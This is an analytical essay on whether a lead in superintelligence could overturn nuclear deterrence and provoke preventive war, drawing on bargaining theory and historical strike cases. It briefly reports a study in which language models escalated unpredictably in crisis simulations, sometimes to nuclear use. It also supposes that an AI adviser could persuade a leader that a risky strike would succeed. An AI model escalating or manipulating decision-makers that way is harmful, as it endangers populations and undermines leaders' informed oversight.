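| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots double in number for the first time | About one year, or a few years |
| Binder | Electricity generation doubles for the first time | About four years |
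| Denain and Rivière | Humanoid production reaches millions a year after demand soars | About three years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy | Decades |

Even the optimists about speed expect new industry to take years to change the balance of power.

### Weapons that need few factories

Robot armies, huge drone fleets and a shield against hundreds of missiles all need new industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion beetle-sized killer drones, more than one for every person on Earth, would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, and suggest that somebody might build them quickly and in secret. Their calculation shows only that the drones would fit, not how quickly they could be built. Denain and Rivière consider 300 to 500 million drones a year ambitious but physically plausible by the end of 2030. At 500 million a year, ten billion drones would take twenty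 years. That is probably an overestimate, because tiny drones need much less material than today's, but no industry for making them on that scale exists yet.

If a working design existed, a few thousand drones for threatening a country's leaders could be ready much sooner. Getting them near people who expect an attack would be harder than making them.

Cyberattacks need the least new hardware. AI systems are already good enough at hacking to worry governments. Binder mentions that the US briefly put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. But victims can often repair their systems, so an attacker needs forces that can exploit the confusion. About an hour before the invasion of February 2022, Russian hackers knocked out a satellite network that Ukraine's army used, and Russia still failed to take Kyiv. A superintelligent hacker might disable far more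 at once, but the attacker would still have to finish the war with the soldiers and weapons it already had.

Pathogens could kill the most people with the least industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless governments had prepared for it. Aschenbrenner imagines a state using one for conquest, either by targeting particular ethnic groups or by withholding the cure from its enemy. Ethnic targeting looks doubtful as a strategy because human populations overlap a great deal genetically and a spreading pathogen can change. Withholding the cure also looks doubtful, because the attacker would have to secretly make hundreds of millions of vaccine doses and give them to its own people. In either case, a nuclear-armed victim that realised what was happening would have days or weeks to retaliate.

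The weapons that could be ready within months are therefore better suited to mass killing or disruption than to conquest. They make a catastrophe soon after superintelligence easier to imagine, but they don't give the side in the lead control over a large country that can fight back.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The leading country might not need new weapons if AI could show it how to destroy a rival's nuclear forces with the missiles it already has. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines mutually assured destruction as a situation in which each side recognises that both have this ability.

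Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a country destroy its rival's deterrent. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that a lead of months would be decisive. They argue that a contest between nuclear powers depends less on who has the bigger economy or army than on who is more willing to risk a nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US can't dictate to Russia on the matters its leaders care about most. By comparison, the 1.4-fold advantage from a six-month industrial lead looks small. To overcome nuclear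 deterrence, the leading country would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot them down in flight.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar barely works under water, and only low-frequency sound travels far through a vast and noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors, pick out faint traces that people would miss, and direct underwater drones. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at once, since a single one can carry up to 200 warheads.

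Missile launchers that travel by road are more exposed. Winter-Levy says the US probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China displays many of its launchers at parades, providing pictures to train an AI. AI could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to search or bomb. The defender could respond with netting, decoys, tunnels and faster trucks, move its launchers at night or under cloud, and shoot down satellites in a crisis. Most of these responses don't require advanced AI.

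An attack on command networks may be the most promising approach. Leaders can shelter in bunkers 700 metres underground, but they need networks to send their orders. If AI-driven hacking delayed those orders long enough, the attacker might have time to destroy the remaining launchers and submarines. But nobody can test such an attack on the real network without risking a war. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells their commanders what to do if the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand.

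Missile defence is at a disadvantage because decoys cost less than interceptors. Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of the roughly 300 missiles that Iran launched in 2024. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, three would still have got through.

A first strike that destroyed 95% of China's nuclear warheads would still fail, because about 30 of the roughly 600 it was estimated to have in 2025 would survive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most leaders would refuse to attack unless they were certain of complete success, and AI can't give them that certainty.

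It's also easy to confuse destroying 95% of the targets with having a 95% chance of destroying them all. If an attacker independently has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it has only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. To have a 95% chance of destroying all ten, it would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because one trick that fooled the sensors might save every submarine.

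Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that technical superiority doesn't guarantee that others will obey. The US lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology, and it didn't use its early atomic monopoly to conquer the world.

### If the takeoff is very fast

The researchers put less weight on these obstacles if AI progress outruns the defender's ability to adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability", and that AI might invent unforeseeable ways of finding submarines. He also concedes that rivals might not notice a country using AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, which helps Aschenbrenner's argument a good deal. They would see missile shields and new ocean sensors being built and have time to respond, but they wouldn't be able to see an improved computer program.

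Aschenbrenner's defenders can make a stronger case than he did. The attacker wouldn't need any one method to work perfectly, because it could combine several. Suppose, using invented percentages, that it secretly finds most of China's nuclear weapons and destroys 95% of the arsenal, leaving 30 warheads. Hacking delays the order to retaliate, which gives the attacker time to destroy half of those. Missile defences then stop 80% of the remaining 15, so three arrive. Three warheads could still kill a million people or more, but a leader who expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence might accept that risk. A superintelligent adviser might also be very good at persuading the leader that the plan would work.

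Deterrence isn't guaranteed, and a lead of a few months is more likely to be decisive against some countries than others. AI can't find a submarine if no sensor has detected it, so a country that keeps quiet submarines at sea would be much safer than one that relies on road-mobile missiles. With existing satellites and a few months' lead, the US might be able to disarm North Korea. Disarming Russia looks far harder, because the attacker would probably need new underwater sensors and much larger missile defences, which take years to build.

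Armed forces would also have to trust the result. Winter-Levy argues that they need time to test new systems, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps, even if the technology changes overnight. Superintelligent planners could do much of this preparation faster. But no simulation can prove that a rival has no hidden submarine or secret order to retaliate, and the leading country would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons assuming that its rival had neither.

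A failed disarming strike would be a catastrophe, and so would a war that began because one side wrongly thought it was about to be disarmed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites work by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn suggesting that the mere impression that an adversary can find a country's nuclear weapons may undermine deterrence. This impression could spread long before the ability existed, especially if AI companies and politicians boasted about it.

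Some of the defender's quickest responses would make an accidental war more likely. A frightened government could put its missiles on higher alert within days, let more officers launch them, or decide to fire as soon as its radar showed an attack. It might also hand some of these decisions to AI. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models may behave better, but a government with only months to protect its deterrent would have little time to test them.

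## Why a state might attack before its rival succeeds

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent can put its missiles on alert or attack the country that threatens it. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk of all-out war will rise as AI speeds up science and weapons development. He isn't sure that nuclear war is a smaller danger than AI that escapes human control.

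He describes two ways this could go wrong. In the first, which he calls fundamental instability, no peaceful arrangement exists that every side would want to keep. For example, one country may be about to outmatch the rest of the world and be unable to credibly promise that it won't crush them. In the second, a failure to navigate, such an arrangement exists, but leaders misread the situation, hold out for better terms, or run out of time to build trust in something unprecedented.

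Cotton-Barratt doesn't estimate the probability of war, but he gives a reason to worry even without knowing whether AI will raise or lower it. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is now 1% a year, and AI is equally likely to multiply or divide it by ten. The risk then becomes either 10% or 0.1%, which averages about 5%. The same arithmetic would apply to any upheaval that might change a small risk a lot, so it gives little reason to worry about AI in particular. For a reason specific to AI, Cotton-Barratt relies on a theory of war by the political scientist James Fearon.

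### Why countries fight when a deal would be cheaper

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that because wars are costly, two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the weak country hands over 80% of what they are fighting about, both avoid the cost of the war. Fearon therefore asks what prevented a deal, since even a government that expected to gain from fighting should have gained more by settling.

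One of his answers is that governments know things about their own strength that they can't convincingly tell anyone else. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight. Japan was willing to compromise, and Russia might have conceded more if it had known what Japan's leaders knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan for winning by explaining it.

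Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem. Both sides may know everything relevant and still fail to make a deal, because one of them will later have a reason to break it. A country that is growing stronger will be able to demand more in future, whatever it promises now. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other has grown stronger.

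German leaders in 1914 feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, even if it never attacked. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

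Fearon also considers disputes over things that can't be divided, but finds them less convincing as a cause of war because governments can usually trade one issue for another. Cotton-Barratt mostly agrees, but suggests that AI might create a few such disputes, for instance if one country would not tolerate powerful AI anywhere and another insisted on building it.

AI probably makes both main problems worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. Cotton-Barratt adds that a country with a secret technological advantage can't demonstrate it on a small scale without giving its rivals a chance to learn from it.

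The commitment problem is more serious. Governments keep many of their promises because others can punish them if they don't. If superintelligence made a country impossible to punish, whether it kept its earlier treaties would depend on its goodwill.

### How a sudden loss of power leads to war

*War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, works out when a shift in power makes a deal impossible. It compares what a country would lose by waiting one period with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. If the loss is larger than the surplus, the two governments go to war, even if both are rational and know everything about each other.

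A simplified version of his model shows why. Two countries divide 1 unit of something valuable each year. If they fight, the winner takes all of it from then on, and the war reduces the declining country's payoff by 0.1 units a year. Both countries value a unit next year at 0.9 times a unit this year, so receiving 1 unit a year forever is worth 10 today. If the declining country has a 50% chance of winning now, war is worth 10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4 to it. To keep the peace, the rising country has to offer it a deal worth at least 4.

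Suppose the declining country's chance of winning will fall to 45% next year and stay there. From then on, the rising country will offer it only what a war would be worth to it at those odds, which is 3.5 next year, or 3.15 today. That is 0.85 less than the declining country would expect from fighting now. The rising country can make up the difference by conceding 0.85 of this year's unit, so the two countries avoid war.

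Now suppose the declining country's chance of winning will fall to 5% next year. A war then would cost it more than it could expect to win, so the rising country will be able to keep everything. The most the rising country can offer now is all of this year's unit, worth 1, but fighting now is worth 4 to the declining country. The rising country might sincerely want to promise more, but both sides know that next year it will have no reason to keep the promise.

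Writing *p* for the declining country's chance of winning, and dividing everything by 10, the declining country fights if:

(*p* now − 0.1) − 0.9 × (*p* next year − 0.1) > 0.1

The second bracket counts as zero if it is negative, because the rising country can take everything but no more. The left side is 0.085 (below 0.1) for the fall to 45% and 0.40 (above 0.1) for the fall to 5%.

The large fall leads to war because it happens all at once. If the same fall from 50% to 5% is spread evenly over several years, the rising country can make a new concession each year:

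| Length of the fall | Loss in the first year | Concession needed in the first year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 5 points | 0.85 | Peace |
| 7 years | 6.4 points | 0.98 | Peace |
| 6 years | 7.5 points | 1.08 | War |
| 3 years | 15 points | 1.75 | War |
| 1 year | 45 points | 4 | War |

The rising country can never concede more than 1 unit in a year, so the declining country does better by attacking if its fall takes six years, but not if it takes seven.

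Fearon noted that a rising country that fears an attack might prevent it by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this with territory. The leader in AI could share chips, or give other countries a say in what its systems do. This works best with things that countries can hand over in small amounts. A trained model is hard to share that way, because a single copy gives the recipient everything except the chips to run it on.

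### What the rival's leaders would have to think

To apply this argument to superintelligence, we have to assume a good deal about the country that is behind. It will attack only if its leaders:

- see that their rival is getting close
- believe that superintelligence would change the balance of power as much as its supporters claim
- expect the rival to dominate them afterwards
- can still stop the project
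- prefer a war to submission

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence accept most of this list, because they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt both assumptions for the sake of argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. If both are true, Chinese and Russian leaders would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a war to stop it.

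Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the US to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the US would have no need to hurry.
- It might hide how far it has got. This is unlikely to work, because the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. But then the race would be very close, and the US would have no lead to spend on safety.

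Spying makes the situation worse, because the US gains little by racing if China can steal American models, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

They think the attack could be more limited than an all-out nuclear one. A government might hope to destroy enough data centres and chip factories with hacking, conventional missiles or a few small nuclear weapons, and to keep the war limited. They also cite a war game about AI races by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which players who were behind regularly went to war. That is weak evidence, because players risk nothing by starting a war and a game's designers decide how much AI changes the balance of power.

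The argument is a good reply to someone who is sure of both assumptions. It doesn't show that war is likely, since Katzke and Futerman don't argue that the assumptions are true, or that racing is always irrational. In one of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman want inspections that would assure each government that the other is holding back, because they think each would then hold back too.

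### Why the rival might hold back

Even leaders who expected to be outmatched might not attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the US going to war with another nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity" in data centres. They also expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and doubt that an attack could eliminate a rival's whole programme.

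Nuclear retaliation would make war far more damaging than in the example, where the damage equals a fifth of what the declining country could expect to win. If the damage were four-fifths of that amount or more (at least 0.4 a year), the declining country would never fight, however far its chances of winning were about to fall, because a single year of concessions would be worth at least as much as a war. A nuclear exchange would very probably do more damage than that.

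But the example also assumes that a state that submits will, at worst, receive nothing. Leaders may expect something far worse, especially if they think they would lose their own lives or see their country disappear. Suppose they value victory at 1 a year and being dominated at −1, and war lowers the value of either outcome by 0.6 a year. With even odds, fighting is worth −0.6 a year. Submission brings one good year at best and then −1 a year forever, which averages −0.8 after discounting, so they would choose war. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

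Doubts about AI weaken the motive to attack, but perhaps less than one would expect. In the earlier example, where war does 0.1 of damage a year, leaders might be unsure whether their chance of winning will fall to 5% or stay at 50%. They would attack if they thought the fall was more than about 17% likely. If the war did 0.3 of damage a year, the threshold would be about 44%. Doubt is therefore a much better protection between countries that could do each other terrible damage. It also protects better if leaders can wait for more evidence, which they can't do in this example because next year will be too late.

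An attack might also delay the rival too briefly to be worthwhile. The example assumes that the war's outcome is permanent, but a country whose data centres have been bombed can build new ones, and its researchers will remember what they learned. If an attack postponed domination by only two years, it would be worth about 0.76 to the declining country, less than the 1 unit it could get by keeping the peace. A delay of three years would be worth about 1.08, slightly more than peace. Sabotage short of war might achieve the same delay with smaller losses.

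The leaders would also have to expect their rival to dominate them, and researchers disagree about whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. But according to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argued in 2025 that even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

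In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways a preventive war might start and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also found that a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent someone else from getting one.

Here the leader attacks, whereas in the usual story the country that is behind does. This still fits Powell's model, because a leader whose monopoly is about to end is also strong now and weaker later. The leader might also have better weapons, and so expect to lose less in a war. Cotton-Barratt describes a similar danger. If new weapons favoured the attacker, even a country with a clear lead might strike to stop others from developing them.

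### When leaders miss a deal that exists

Cotton-Barratt thinks it is probably easier to prevent a failure to navigate than to remove fundamental instability. New technologies may arrive faster than leaders can work out their implications, and leaders will have no similar experience to learn from. A government might wrongly conclude that it had to attack, or that its rival was behaving so irrationally that war was the safest choice. He therefore wants researchers to explain the strategic situation to governments early.

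Better information doesn't always make leaders more peaceful. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which was at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions to find out. As the British became more certain of his aims, they became more certain that they would rather fight than satisfy him. Similarly, an accurate report on a rival's AI might calm a government that had imagined something worse, or give an unsure government the proof it needed to attack.

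Leaders' interests may also differ from their country's. In another of Powell's models, the faction that runs a country may choose to fight even though the country as a whole would do better to settle, because victory would help the faction stay in power. Cotton-Barratt worries that AI could strengthen this motive. A dictator who expected AI to replace his soldiers and officials would have less reason to care that a nuclear war was unpopular. Even elected leaders might stop thinking that their future depended on the next election.

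National pride could also make peace harder, for instance if peace required countries to give up some sovereignty to an international body. Cotton-Barratt would like governments to agree early on how to share the power AI brings as well as the wealth, since many people and institutions want power for its own sake.

He hopes AI itself might eventually help. If both sides trusted an AI system to judge whether they were keeping a treaty, and gave it enough authority to enforce the treaty, they could make promises that are impossible today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests better lie detection, as well as superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. But a rival would have to check that the leader had trained its AI to refuse, which it can't see from outside. And if the leader's government didn't fully control its AI, even a sincere promise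 from that government would give the rival little assurance. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to arrive before anyone trusts such tools enough to use them.

### Too slow to provoke a war, or too fast to allow one

*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a post on the blog The Metasophist, argues that a very fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, contrary to what the examples so far suggest. A weaker country could do little if a stronger one reached superintelligence first, and if the weaker country was ahead, its nuclear weapons would deter the stronger one from attacking. Afterwards the winner could persuade or coerce everyone else without a war. The post adds that this is little comfort, because those who have held unchecked power have rarely been benign.

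It also expects a slow takeoff to be fairly peaceful, because several countries would have similar AI and none would be about to outmatch the others. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual progress would usually let rivals keep up, but add that if a slow project were visibly heading for a decisive advantage, its rivals would have plenty of time to interfere. So a slow takeoff is reassuring only if the leader's advantage stays small or grows slowly enough for concessions to make up for it.

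This suggests that the danger is greatest when power shifts at an intermediate speed. Suppose a government needs six months to notice what its rival is doing, decide to attack and prepare. If the shift takes two months, the government has no time to act. If it takes seven years or more, then in the example above the rising country can keep making large enough concessions to prevent an attack. If it takes between six months and six years, the government has time to attack, and the shift is too fast for concessions to prevent it.

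Those limits come from invented numbers. A rival with missiles ready and the data centres already located might need only weeks to attack. Greater losses from war lower the top of the dangerous range, but only slightly at first. With losses of 0.3 a year, war is worthwhile if the shift takes up to five years, and with losses of 0.39, if it takes up to four. At 0.4, war is never worthwhile.

The general pattern is more reliable than the limits, because it follows from the facts that a country can concede only so much in a year and that an attack takes time to organise. But this support is theoretical, and nobody has observed a takeoff at any speed. Specialists disagree even about which period is most dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes differing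 views on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before human-level AI or from the rapid race itself.

Many estimates of takeoff speed lie in the middle range. Chan and colleagues calculate that a tenfold speed-up would come 17 months after research is fully automated, and *AI 2027* puts superintelligence nine months after automated coding. If the leader then needs a few years to build new weapons, the shift in military power would probably still take less than seven years.

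The argument that a very fast takeoff is less likely to lead to war also assumes that the takeoff comes as a surprise. If a government believes that superintelligence will arrive within a few weeks of AI research being automated, it will conclude that its last chance to attack is before that automation happens. It would have to act on suspicion, so a rumour of a coming two-month takeoff could be more dangerous than the takeoff itself.

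For similar reasons, Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, though he finds it hard to identify actions that would bring one about. He thinks a temporary pause could make things worse if progress was more explosive afterwards, or if some countries kept working in secret. If governments stop for five years and the shift in power then takes one year, the country that is behind still faces the whole loss in a single year, unless the governments have used the pause to agree on what each will get.

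## What states did when a rival was about to get the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the nearest historical parallel to a race for superintelligence. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and what it did in that time is evidence of whether a country with a terrible new weapon uses its lead. Other countries have since seen a rival get close to building the bomb, and we can count how often they attacked first.

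### Four years with the only bomb

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than a month after its first test. It was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether the bomb was a reason to start one. It then had a monopoly until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, and it did not use the weapon again in those four years.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers than the official ones, but the official figures are probably more reliable. The US government kept them secret until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

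| American warheads | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |
| Official figures | – | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |

Even these numbers overstate the arsenal's strength. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for seven bombs and none ready to drop. Only a few dozen bombers could carry them, and those bombers had to fly from bases much closer to the Soviet Union than the United States was. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

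Hardly anyone who argued about using the bomb knew how many the United States had. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials and senior officers knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of his speech.

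Some well-placed people wanted to exploit the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would not let any country they didn't fully trust build atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to build them before it became a threat. Malin (2009) quotes him in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation* as an early example of a persistent idea. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Scholars still disagree about how far he would have gone.

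The other two famous examples date from after the American monopoly ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, reportedly said in 1950 that he saw no reason to wait even until tomorrow to attack the Russians. That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that America should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech, and President Truman later made Matthews ambassador to Ireland.

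That timing fits the theory of preventive war fairly well, since the theory says states attack because they are about to lose their lead. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, its leaders thought they had plenty of time. Three weeks after the Soviet test, before analysts had confirmed it, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

The government had several kinds of reason for refusing, and they don't all carry over to AI.

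- **Moral.** An attack would have killed millions of civilians without warning, and Americans remembered Pearl Harbor as a crime. Truman told the country in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. This objection would be weaker if AI could disable a rival's forces while killing few people.
- **Political.** The armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years because voters wanted the soldiers home. America's allies in Europe would also have suffered most from a Soviet counterattack. Allies would still be exposed in a war over AI, but a government with robots and AI administrators might need fewer willing citizens.
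- **Practical.** Bombs were scarce, and somebody would have had to occupy the largest country on Earth afterwards. A company can copy a trained model in hours, so the leader in AI might have all its hackers and planners at once. Anything it had to manufacture would accumulate slowly, as the bombs did.

The risk of nuclear retaliation would be a much greater obstacle to a preventive attack now. The Soviet Union couldn't reach American cities with atomic bombs in 1948, but Russia and China can today.

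The 1950s are a better test of restraint, because most of the practical obstacles to attacking had gone. By 1953 the United States had over a thousand warheads, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, but it expected the Soviet Union to catch up. President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo that year whether a duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. His government formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

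The monopoly also gave America less influence than one might expect. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, although only America had the atomic bomb. If superintelligence resembles the early bomb, other states may refuse to be intimidated until its owner has built a large arsenal, and by then they may have caught up.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

America next faced this choice over China, a much weaker rival. In January 1955, Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy became president six years later, and one adviser recalled him saying that a Chinese test was likely to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later described the White House discussions of an attack as mere talk. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show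 that officials also did a good deal of planning.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent civilian officials a list of ways to put pressure on China, including sabotage, a blockade, air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who was known as a hawk, called overt military force "unrealistic" in the covering memo. The chiefs thought an attack would be much safer with Soviet approval, because Moscow's attitude might determine whether China gave in or the war spread.

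In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He thought having the bomb would make China "more restrained", since in his experience whoever lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such a distant target without being shot down. He didn't want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Three months later the chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

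Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia. He reasoned that China couldn't strike back at America if American forces hit it, and that its leaders were cautious in practice whatever they said in public. In April 1964 he finished a second study, on attacking China's nuclear facilities. He thought an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, might miss facilities nobody had found, and could lead to retaliation against Taiwan or American bases.

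On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting the test go ahead unless war broke out with China for other reasons, and he agreed. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador once more, without success. China tested its bomb on 16 October. Burr and Richelson argue that Johnson decided as he did mainly to avoid a war with China, but also because of Soviet indifference and the coming election.

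America didn't attack first in this case, but that's weak evidence that a state wouldn't do so over superintelligence. Robert Johnson argued that the threat was too small to outweigh the drawbacks of an attack. If he had believed that the test would let China dominate America within a year, the same reasoning might have favoured attacking. And four or five years is a long delay if a state expects the decisive events to happen within two.

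The time the US government took to study the problem is also worrying. Kennedy was calling a nuclear China intolerable in January 1963, before anyone in his government had carefully studied what it would mean or what an attack would achieve. The first widely circulated study came nine months later, and the second six months after that. The government had time to correct its first impression because China did not finish the bomb until autumn 1964. If the whole crisis had lasted three months, Kennedy would have had to decide based only on his initial alarm.

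American intelligence was poor even with that much time. China was enriching uranium at a plant in Lanzhou, but analysts assumed that it would use plutonium and watched what they thought was a plutonium reactor at Baotou. They had photographed the Lanzhou plant, but Johnson thought it might be impossible to complete. In late August 1964, analysts judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, but China tested a bomb 51 days later.

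### The countries that did attack

In the best-known attack on a nuclear facility, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor in Iraq, in June 1981. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already fighting Iran and did not start a war with Israel.

It is harder to say whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. France refused to help the programme afterwards, which was a real loss. But according to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain experience, not to produce plutonium for weapons, and the attack provoked a far more determined effort. When the Gulf War interrupted that effort in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Malin quotes an Iraqi nuclear scientist, Imad Khadduri, who said that before the raid "we were only dabbling".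 Khadduri is not a neutral witness, but the programme's growth in the 1980s supports his account.

The raid on Syria in September 2007 went better for Israel. It destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar that had been built with North Korean help and wasn't yet operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins and didn't retaliate. Israel officially said nothing about the raid for over a decade, which made it easier for Syria's president not to respond. Few governments complained. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor, but he refused because he thought attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause a severe backlash.

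Iran had spread its nuclear programme across many sites, some of them deep underground. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked those sites, along with air defences, military commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with its heaviest bunker-busting bombs. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days. About a thousand people died in Iran and about thirty in Israel. American estimates of how long the attacks had set back the programme ranged from a few months to two years, and inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

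The ceasefire lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. The attackers had aims beyond the nuclear programme, so fear of the bomb doesn't fully explain this war. But it illustrates a problem with attacks that only delay a nuclear programme. If the target can rebuild, the attacker will face the same choice again, with a rival that has more reason to want the weapon.

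The consequences of these attacks have ranged from almost nothing to a regional war. None led to a war between great powers, and none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

### What made attacks more likely

These famous cases might be unusual. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) also covers less famous ones, collecting the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without the bomb. It found that countries were more likely to attack or consider it if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter them.

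The last result is surprising, because fear of the consequences appears in the accounts of several decisions. Fuhrmann himself writes that America did not attack Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because the military consequences looked too severe, and that India worried about condemnation when it considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant. Perhaps the statistical measures of these consequences were too crude to detect their influence. With so few attacks to study, I'd trust the documents more than the statistics here.

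The finding about past conflict is better supported. The estimated effect is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and FORRT, a project that tracks replications of published studies, records that another team got the same figure from the original data and code. This rules out a mistake in the computation, though it doesn't test the result on new cases. The 95% interval is roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

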